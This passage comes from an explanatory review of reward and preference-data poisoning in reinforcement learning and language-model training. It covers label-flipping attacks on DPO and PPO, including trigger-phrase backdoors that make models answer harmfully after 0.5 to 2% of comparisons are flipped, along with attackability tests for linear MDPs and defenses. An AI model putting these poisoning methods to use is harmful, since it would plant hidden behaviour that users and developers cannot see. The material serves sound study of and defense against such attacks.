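Yang and colleagues can still prove that some attacks are impossible. Suppose no flip shifts the gradient by more than 1, and the designer needs a total shift of 5. If the vectors are all at right angles, 24 flips are too few. If they can all point the same way, 5 flips might be enough. In general, no attack with $K$ flips can succeed if

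$$(\|g^{\dagger}\|-\varepsilon)^2 > B^2\bigl[K+\mu K(K-1)\bigr],$$

where $g^{\dagger}$ is the original gradient at the target, ε is the permitted error in the gradient, $B$ is the largest shift from one flip, and μ is the greatest similarity between any two shifts, from 0 for right angles to 1 for parallel vectors. In the example, with no permitted error and μ at 0.2, this rules out any attack with 9 or fewer flips. A data set full of similar comparisons has a high μ, so the theorem offers less protection.

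Dissimilar comparisons also make the right flips easier to identify. Yang and colleagues prove that a fast greedy search finds them when μ is low enough. In a synthetic test with 200 comparisons, this guarantee covered attacks with up to three flips, and the search usually found the right flips in larger attacks too. A slower method based on lattices can recover the smallest possible set of flips, but verifying a condition that guarantees this requires checking a vast number of combinations.

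They also tested both methods on 50 comparisons from the Stanford Human Preferences data set. They chose seven labels, computed the policy that flipping them would produce, and made that policy the target. Both methods recovered all seven flips. After retraining, the policy was 0.224 away from the original and 0.012 from the target. The greedy search took about 0.0001 seconds and the lattice method about 0.7 seconds. These results confirm that the methods can find a solution when one exists, but the way the target was chosen guaranteed that one did. The attack also changed 14% of the labels.

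### How far does the theory reach towards language models?

The theorems assume that the designer knows the features and that training finds the exact optimum. A language model's features change during training, so how a flipped label shifts the gradient depends on the current model, and the designer can no longer add up fixed vectors. Several reward models may also fit the same labels equally well, and which one training finds can depend on where it starts. Nika and colleagues say it is unclear whether their attacks are feasible outside the linear setting. They also assume that the designer can write an answer with almost any combination of features.

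Part of the theory still works in practice. Kusaka and colleagues took an existing attack that flips 5% of the labels to make a model's answers longer, and used their program to remove redundant flips. They then trained three language models with DPO, which also updated the features. With 73,907 comparisons, they removed 8 to 13% of the flips without a consistent loss of effect. With 160,800 comparisons, they removed 20 to 30%, but the effect weakened. The smallest model's answers became 27% longer instead of 55%. On a third data set, with fewer comparisons than features, they could remove none, as the theory predicts.

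In experiments comparing the two training methods, DPO was easier to poison than a reward model with PPO. Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, flipped labels so that a model would give harmful answers whenever a trigger phrase appeared in the prompt. When they trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model with DPO, flipping 2% of the comparisons made it answer every triggered test prompt harmfully. With a reward model and PPO, flipping 5% had no meaningful effect.

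These results do not refute Nika and colleagues' theorem, which concerns added comparisons and linear models. Since RLHF and DPO have the same ideal solution, the difference between them probably comes from how real training falls short of it. PPO learns from answers the model itself generates, so a high reward for harmful answers has little effect if the model almost never gives them. The same problem slowed the Q-learner that had to reach the far end of a chain before it could learn what to do there.

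Another result from Sanderson and colleagues fits this explanation. Before the preference stage, developers usually fine-tune a model on example answers. Corrupting 2% of the examples that teach the model to refuse harmful requests had almost no lasting effect if the later preference data were clean. But when the researchers also flipped 5% of the reward model's comparisons, the harmful behaviour survived PPO. The cost of an attack on one stage can therefore depend on what happens in another. Sanderson and colleagues leave out GRPO, a newer training method, arguing that it resists poisoned preference data under their assumptions.

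Pathmanathan and colleagues found that the choice of comparisons matters as much as their number. On Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, flipping a random 4% of the comparisons under DPO gave triggered answers an average harmfulness rating of 3.43 out of 5. Flipping only 0.5%, about 212 comparisons, gave 3.42 when the researchers used a cleanly trained copy of the model to choose them. Earlier work on PPO had also needed about 4%, so the two training methods looked similar except when the attacker could choose which comparisons to flip. Choosing comparisons this way requires detailed access, and the most influential ones for Llama 2 hardly overlapped with those for the other two models tested.

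A trigger also reduces the amount of data that must be corrupted. The target policy differs from the original only on prompts that contain the trigger, and the clean data include few or no comparisons for such prompts. As with a rare record in the two-state example, the corrupted comparisons therefore have little evidence to outweigh. Without a trigger, Pathmanathan and colleagues had to corrupt far more of the data, and flipping a selected 25% of the comparisons had about the same effect as flipping a random 50%.

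Models differ so much in vulnerability that no single percentage of altered data can serve as a threshold. In *PoisonBench*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) trained 22 models with DPO after altering 3% of the comparisons to favour answers that mention a chosen brand or political topic. When the trigger was present, the share of answers that mentioned the target rose by an average of 82 percentage points in the most affected model and by less than 1 point in the least affected. Size did not explain the difference. In Llama 2, the increase was 67 points at 7 billion parameters and 12 at 13 billion, but in Qwen 2.5 it was 8 points at 0.5 billion and 78 at 14 billion. The largest model tested had 32 billion parameters, so these results are a poor basis for estimating how much data an attacker would have to alter to affect a much larger one.

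## When does a reward change fail, and how can a learner defend itself?

Most attackers in the earlier sections could set each reward to any number, and their victims trusted those rewards. If the rewards must satisfy certain constraints, there may be no successful change within the attacker's budget. A learner that suspects tampering can also choose a policy that is less exposed to it.

### When rewards must stay within a range

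In the two-state example, an attacker who wants a learner to move at every step keeps the total cost low by lowering only the reward for staying. If every reported reward must lie between 0 and 1, the attacker can lower that reward from 1 to no less than 0. Moving also earns 0, so it can tie with staying but not beat it.

Rangi, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the Limits of Poisoning Attacks in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, found a case where the attacker cannot make the target policy even tie for best. The environment again has two states in which the agent can stay or move, but the learner now plays many episodes of two steps each. Staying earns 0.25 in A and 0.6 in B, moving earns 1 in either state, and the target is to stay at every step. The attacker may alter a reward only when the learner departs from the target policy, and must keep it between 0 and 1.

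An agent that starts in A and follows the target policy earns 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. An agent that moves to B and then stays there earns the altered reward for moving plus 0.6. The attacker can lower the reward for moving to 0 but cannot change the 0.6, because the target policy prescribes staying in B. Following the target policy from A therefore earns at least 0.1 less than moving to B and staying there.

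The attacker could succeed by also changing the rewards for the target policy's own actions. Raising the reward for staying in A from 0.25 to just above 0.3 would be enough. But the attacker would then have to add about 0.05 every time the learner stayed in A, so the total cost would grow in proportion to time.

Tampering with the agent's actions does not help on its own. If the attacker turns the agent's first move into a stay, the agent earns 0.5, the same as under the target. But if the attacker also reports a reward of 0 for that move, the departure earns only 0.25. Rangi and colleagues proved that combining the two kinds of tampering can make an efficient learner adopt any target policy, at a total cost of about √T over T episodes. If rewards are unbounded, changing rewards alone achieves the same rate, even if the attacker initially knows little more than the range of the average rewards.

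The counterexample proves that some targets are out of reach, but it does not give a general way to recognise them.

### Actions that share features

*When Can You Poison Rewards?* gives a test for linear MDPs. In a linear MDP, a list of $d$ numbers called features, written $\phi(s,a)$, describes each action in each state. The reward is a weighted sum of the features, and the next-state probabilities also depend linearly on them, so Q values are weighted sums of the features too. An ordinary table of rewards is the special case where every action in every state has its own feature.

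When actions share features, the attacker cannot change their rewards independently. Suppose a shop's software recommends either a 0.4-kilo or a 0.8-kilo bag of coffee and receives a reward of 1 per kilo. The attacker wants it to recommend the small bag. If the software learned a separate reward for each bag, the attacker could succeed by lowering the large bag's reward by slightly more than 0.4.

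But suppose the software predicts rewards from weight alone, so it learns only one number, the reward per kilo. Raising the small bag's predicted reward by 0.1 then raises the large bag's by 0.2. Once the software recommends the small bag almost every time and receives the true reward of 0.4, it will estimate a reward of about 1 per kilo and predict about 0.8 for the large bag. Occasional false reports about the large bag will barely change that estimate. The attacker could make the software predict that coffee loses money, so that the small bag loses less than the large one, but only by falsifying the small bag's reward almost every time.

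A second feature can make the attack possible. Suppose the large bag also comes with 0.6 units of plastic, which the software records but which does not affect the true reward. The attacker can report rewards as if each unit of plastic reduced the reward by 1. The large bag's reported reward then drops from 0.8 to 0.2, while the small bag's stays at 0.4.

### A test for linear MDPs

Let $\theta_h$ be the true reward weights at step $h$ of an episode and $\theta_h^{\dagger}$ the altered ones. The test is a convex program that looks for the largest possible Q-value margin:

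$$\begin{aligned}
\varepsilon^{*} = \max_{\varepsilon,\,\theta^{\dagger}}\quad & \varepsilon\\
\text{subject to}\quad & Q_{\theta^{\dagger}}(s,\pi^{\dagger}(s)) \ge Q_{\theta^{\dagger}}(s,a) + \varepsilon,\\
& \phi(s,\pi^{\dagger}(s))\cdot\theta_h^{\dagger} = \phi(s,\pi^{\dagger}(s))\cdot\theta_h,\\
& \|\theta_h^{\dagger}\|_2 \le \sqrt{d}.
\end{aligned}$$

The first two constraints apply at every step, in every state the target policy visits at that step. The first makes the target's action beat every other action $a$ by at least ε. The second keeps the target's own rewards unchanged, so the attacker alters no rewards when the learner complies. The third limits the size of the altered weights.

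With weight as the only feature, the second constraint fixes the reward per kilo at 1, so $\varepsilon^{*}$ is 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4. With plastic as a second feature, the third constraint allows a coefficient on plastic as low as −1, and $\varepsilon^{*}$ is 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2.

By the theorem, the environment is attackable exactly when $\varepsilon^{*}$ is positive. "Attackable" means that for any no-regret learner, some attack makes it follow the target policy in all but a vanishing share of episodes, while the total cost grows more slowly than the number of episodes. If an environment is not attackable, the researchers call it intrinsically robust with respect to that target policy.

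If $\varepsilon^{*}$ is positive, the attacker reports the rewards implied by the program's weights whenever the learner departs from the target. The earlier argument for non-target-only changes then bounds the number of departures by the learner's regret divided by $\varepsilon^{*}$. In the coffee example with plastic, a learner with a regret of 1,000 after a million recommendations would recommend the large bag at most 5,000 times. Each such recommendation costs the attacker 0.6, so the total cost is at most 3,000.

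To prove the other direction, it is enough to find one no-regret learner that resists. The researchers use LSVI-UCB, which estimates Q values by regression on the features, adds a bonus for uncertainty and takes the action with the highest total. Suppose a sublinear-cost attack made this learner follow the target in nearly every episode. The learner would see the target's actions in proportion to $T$, while the total change to the rewards would grow more slowly. The average change would therefore shrink towards zero, and the learner's estimates for those actions would approach the truth. Since the learner kept choosing them, its estimates for the other actions could not be higher. The researchers use the learner's fitted weights to construct a solution to the program with a margin of at least zero, apart from errors that vanish as $T$ grows. If $\varepsilon^{*}$ is negative, no such solution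 exists, so the attack cannot exist either.

This shows that at least one fairly standard learner resists, but a different learner might not. To satisfy the third constraint, the learner in the proof penalises large weights more heavily than LSVI-UCB normally does, though its regret is still sublinear. When $\varepsilon^{*}$ is exactly zero, the argument covers only attacks of the kind in the program, whose rewards come from one fixed set of weights.

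### What counts as a successful attack

Whether a reward change can fail depends on the limit placed on the altered rewards. The researchers report that their program gives −0.1 for Rangi and colleagues' counterexample, which matches the shortfall of 0.1. That value holds only if the altered rewards must stay between 0 and 1. The norm limit alone would allow a reward of −1 for moving, which is more than low enough to make the target policy best. The same proof works with a cap on each change, as in *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*.

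Whether the attack succeeds also depends on where the learner must follow the target policy. The target's action has to be the best one at every step in every state the target visits, but the learner's actions in other states don't matter. If every episode in the counterexample started in A, the target would never visit B, so the attacker could lower the reward for staying in B to 0, raising $\varepsilon^{*}$ from −0.1 to 0.25. Rangi and colleagues require the target to be best in every state, so their attacker would still fail.

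An attacker who cannot enforce one policy may be able to enforce a similar one. Suppose the shop sells bags of bean X, bags of bean Y and a half-and-half mix, with rewards of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.6. If the features are the amounts of the two beans, the mix always earns the average of the other two rewards, so no weights can make it strictly the best. But an attacker who would accept either the mix or X can lower the weight on Y enough to stop the software from recommending Y.

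The program extends to sets of permitted actions like this one if all the candidate policies visit the same states. Otherwise, it may choose rewards that work for one candidate but make a different candidate's first action look better. The learner can take that action because it is permitted, and may then reach a state that the first candidate never visits, where the program has not made the permitted actions best. The attacker therefore has to solve a separate program for each candidate.

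### Tests with learned features

Few realistic environments come with features that make them linear, so the researchers trained neural networks to find features that make an environment approximately linear. They used a small grid world called FrozenLake and three standard control tasks, in which a simulated robot runs, a car climbs a hill and a pendulum balances. Each training run produced different features, so the same environment could be vulnerable in one run and robust in another. The researchers stopped training early and tuned the settings by hand until they had 100 vulnerable and 100 robust sets of features for each environment.

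They then attacked a learner for up to 20,000 episodes. They checked whether the attacker's total cost grew more slowly than a straight line fitted to its early growth, and whether the learner ended up behaving as the attacker wanted, for example by running backwards. The table shows how often the outcome matched the prediction.

| Environment | Vulnerable: cost levelled off | Vulnerable: attacker's goal met | Robust: cost kept growing | Robust: attacker's goal not met |
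|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrozenLake | 100% | 98% | 100% | 93% |
| Running robot | 100% | 100% | 94% | 91% |
| Car on a hill | 100% | 98% | 92% | 88% |
| Pendulum | 100% | 97% | 95% | 93% |

These are high rates for environments that only roughly fit the theory. But they are better evidence that attacks succeed on vulnerable features than that robust features resist every attack, because the attack came from the program and was likely to fail wherever the program found no positive margin. The results also concern the features rather than the environment, since the same simulated robot can be vulnerable with one set of features and robust with another. The researchers say their prediction may not hold for the original environment.

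The test is also sensitive to errors in the features. When the researchers added noise to artificial linear MDPs with 20 states, 5 actions and 10 features, even a little noise in the features often changed the verdict, while noise in the transition probabilities never did. With the strongest noise in the reward weights, the verdict stayed the same in at least 98% of clear cases, but in only 60% of cases where $\varepsilon^{*}$ was within 0.1 of zero.

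### Working backwards from an attack

A learner in a vulnerable environment may still distrust its rewards. *Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning* (Banihashem, Singla and Radanovic, 2023) studies a learner that receives a complete set of altered rewards and knows the transition probabilities. It does not know the original rewards, but it assumes that the attacker made the smallest change that gives the target policy a certain score margin. Such an attacker stops as soon as the target policy reaches that margin, which leaves a recognisable pattern.

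One of their examples has a single state and seven actions. The best action originally earns 10, another earns 9 and the attacker's target earns 3. The other four actions earn less than the altered rewards of the top two, so the attacker can ignore them. With a margin of 1 and a Euclidean cost, the attacker changes three rewards:

| | Best action | Second-best action | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original reward | 10 | 9 | 3 |
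| Altered reward | 7 | 7 | 8 |

The learner sees only the second row. It can tell that the target is the action with a reward of 8, since that is now the highest. The attacker could have lowered only the rewards of the two actions exactly 1 below it. Under the Euclidean norm, the total reduction equals the increase for the target, so the three original rewards must also add up to 22. A learner that picks each of these actions a third of the time is therefore certain to average 22/3, or about 7.33. Following the altered rewards would earn only 3.

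No other policy has a better guarantee. Choosing the target more often than one of the other two actions would be risky, because the target's original reward could have been arbitrarily low. Avoiding the target altogether would guarantee only 7.

In general, the learner solves

$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{R}\;\rho(\pi;R)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \hat R \text{ being the cheapest attack on } R.$$

Here $\hat R$ is the altered reward function and $R$ is a candidate for the original. The learner considers every $R$ that an optimal attacker would have turned into $\hat R$, and chooses the policy with the highest worst-case score across these candidates.

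The possible originals have a simple description. The attack moves the rewards to the nearest point of a flat-sided region, and the shortest route to a flat side meets it at a right angle. The originals must therefore lie straight out from the sides that $\hat R$ touches. Each of these sides corresponds to a neighbour policy that scores exactly the margin below the target. Let Θ be the set of state–action pairs that define those neighbours, and let $\psi^{\pi}(s,a)$ be how often policy π takes action $a$ in state $s$. Then

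$$R = \hat R + \sum_{(s,a)\in\Theta}\alpha_{s,a}\bigl(\psi^{\pi^{\dagger}\{s;a\}}-\psi^{\pi^{\dagger}}\bigr),\qquad \alpha_{s,a}\ge 0.$$

The learner does not know the numbers $\alpha_{s,a}$, which may be arbitrarily large. It needs a policy whose score cannot fall as they grow, so it solves the linear program

$$\max_{\psi}\;\langle\psi,\hat R\rangle\quad\text{subject to}\quad \bigl\langle\psi^{\pi^{\dagger}\{s;a\}}-\psi^{\pi^{\dagger}},\,\psi\bigr\rangle\ge 0\ \text{ for every }(s,a)\in\Theta,$$

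where ψ ranges over the visit frequencies that some policy can produce. Angle brackets mean multiplying matching entries and adding the results. The constraints ensure that every possible correction to the rewards leaves the policy's score the same or raises it. The defended policy therefore scores at least as well under the true rewards as it does under the altered ones, and the learner can calculate that guaranteed score without knowing the true rewards.

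Even with the guarantee, the defended policy does not always beat the target. *Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning* (Banihashem, Singla and Radanovic, 2021), an earlier version of the paper, shows that the defence can roughly halve the loss from the attack if actions have little effect on which states the agent visits, apart from terms that depend on the margin and on how well the defended policy scores under the altered rewards. In the seven-action example, the loss falls from 7 to about 2.67. But when one of the paper's conditions fails, some possible original rewards make the defended policy arbitrarily worse than the target.

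### What the learner must know about the attacker

A learner that does not know the attacker's margin can assume an upper limit for it. If the limit is high enough and there has been an attack, the learner can calculate the margin from the altered rewards, because it equals the smallest gap between the target and any neighbour policy. The defence then works as well as if the learner had known the margin. If the limit is too low, the learner concludes that there was no attack and adopts the target.

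A high limit can reduce what the learner earns when nobody is attacking. Suppose the rewards in the seven-action example are genuine, so the best action earns 10 and the next earns 9. A learner that allows for margins up to 2 will treat the gap of 1 as a sign of an attack. It will choose each of these actions half the time and earn an average of 9.5 instead of 10. In one-state problems like this, the loss never exceeds the learner's limit. A learner that allows only for margins below 1 would lose nothing here, but an attack with a margin of 1 would deceive it completely.

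An attacker who knows the learner's limit can choose a margin above it. In the original example, raising the margin from 1 to 2.5 would leave the learner with a limit of 2 unprotected. It would also increase the Euclidean cost from about 6.2 to 7.4, as long as the other four rewards were below 6.5. Banihashem and colleagues left how to choose a limit against such an attacker to future work.

The learner also needs to know how the attacker measures cost. If any measure is possible, the learner may learn nothing from the altered rewards. If the attacker minimises only the largest change, the learner has no guarantee in some problems, because the attacker can change other rewards by the same amount at no extra cost. The learner can solve the problem efficiently if it knows the measure is the sum of the changes or the Euclidean norm.

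If a learner knows only that the cost is measured by some norm other than the largest change, it can still protect itself by avoiding the target policy's action in every state. Any policy that does this scores at least as well under the true rewards as under the altered ones. Finding the policy with the best guarantee is NP-hard in this case.

Banihashem and colleagues tested the Euclidean defence on Rakhsha and colleagues' four-state chain. Under the true rewards, the optimal policy scored 0.34, the attacker's target scored −0.42 and the defended policy scored 0.03, so the defence recovered about 60% of the loss. The defence also clearly improved on the target in a nine-state navigation problem and an 18-state grid world whenever the learner's limit was at least as high as the attacker's margin.

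The defence looks for exact gaps, so noise can hide evidence of the attack. Random noise added after the attack did more harm than noise added before it, although the defended policy still beat the target policy on average. Accepting approximately equal gaps helped when rewards were noisy but could lower the score when they were not. An attacker who changes rewards slightly more than necessary may therefore be harder to defend against than one who makes the smallest possible change.

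### Learning how much to distrust the rewards

A learner that faces the same attacker repeatedly can learn which margin to assume. *Online Defense Strategies for Reinforcement Learning Against Adaptive Reward Poisoning* (Nika, Singla and Radanovic, 2023) models this as a game with $T$ rounds. In each round, the environment supplies a new reward function, and the attacker chooses a margin and alters the rewards. The learner chooses a margin to assume, computes a defended policy and then learns that policy's score under the true rewards. The attacker sees the learner's choices and adapts.

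The learner chooses which margin to assume using Exp3, a standard algorithm that picks among options at random and gradually favours those that have scored well. Its regret is its total shortfall against the best fixed margin in hindsight. With $D$ margins to choose from, the regret over $T$ rounds is at most proportional to $\sqrt{TD\ln D}$. No learner can avoid regret that grows like $\sqrt{T}$ in the worst case, even if it sees the true rewards and the attacker's strategy after each round.

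Nika and colleagues also compared the total loss relative to the best policy under the true rewards:

| How the learner responds | Nobody attacks | An adaptive attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the rewards at face value | No loss | The target's full loss in every round |
| Ignores the current rewards and relies on past true rewards | Can grow in proportion to $T$ | The best defence's loss, plus an amount that can grow in proportion to $T$ |
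| Already knows the best margin to assume | No loss | The best defence's loss |
| Learns the margin with Exp3 | About √T | The best defence's loss, plus about √T |

Without an attack, the Exp3 learner incurs most of its loss while it is learning that the rewards are reliable, so its average loss per round shrinks towards zero.

A second algorithm does better if the true reward functions are independent random draws and the learner sees both the functions and the attacker's strategy after each round. Its regret grows only logarithmically with $T$ if the attacker's margin is fixed, and no faster than about $T^{1/3}$ against several kinds of adaptive attacker.

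In the nine-state navigation problem, the learner chose among 20 margins over 10,000 rounds. Its regret levelled off much sooner than that of a learner that ignored the altered rewards and used Exp3 to choose directly among all 512 policies. The regret of a learner that always assumed a margin of 0.5 grew in proportion to time. In this version of the defence, the learner treats its assumed margin as exact, so overestimating the margin also causes losses. The second algorithm's regret levelled off within 100 rounds.

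Both algorithms depend on feedback that the attacker cannot corrupt. This might be realistic for a company that can audit its results each month, but not for a learner whose only evidence of success is the reward signal under attack.

### Limiting the damage from any attack

Some defences limit the damage without assuming that the attacker minimises cost. BARBAR-RL, introduced by Chen, Du and Jamieson in 2021, has a regret bound of about $\sqrt{T}+C^2$, where $T$ is the number of episodes and $C$ is the total amount of tampering. As Rangi and colleagues point out, an attacker whose total tampering is much less than $\sqrt{T}$ therefore cannot control this learner. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, a total change of 100 over a million episodes adds about 10,000 to the bound, or 0.01 per episode. A total change of 1,000 adds about a million, or 1 per episode, which makes the guarantee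 useless.

With no tampering, the defended learner's regret is about √T, the same rate as for an efficient learner with no defence, although the constants may be larger. This result does not carry over to an attacker whose tampering can exceed about √T, and Rangi and colleagues' combined attack on rewards and actions needs only about that much.

Other researchers try to certify in advance how much damage an attack can do. Most such certificates cover an attacker who corrupts part of a fixed data set before training begins. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, by Park, Fazel and Dvijotham, extends the approach to attackers who adapt while a model learns, for example from untrusted users' feedback. *Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning* covers attackers who may alter states, observations and actions as well as rewards.

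A trained model can also be vulnerable if it keeps learning from rewards during use. *Can In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies transformers that learn a new task from the interactions in their input, without changing their weights. The attacker corrupts only the rewards in that input, so clean training data do not protect the model. The researchers train the model to use a learning procedure that tolerates corrupted rewards.
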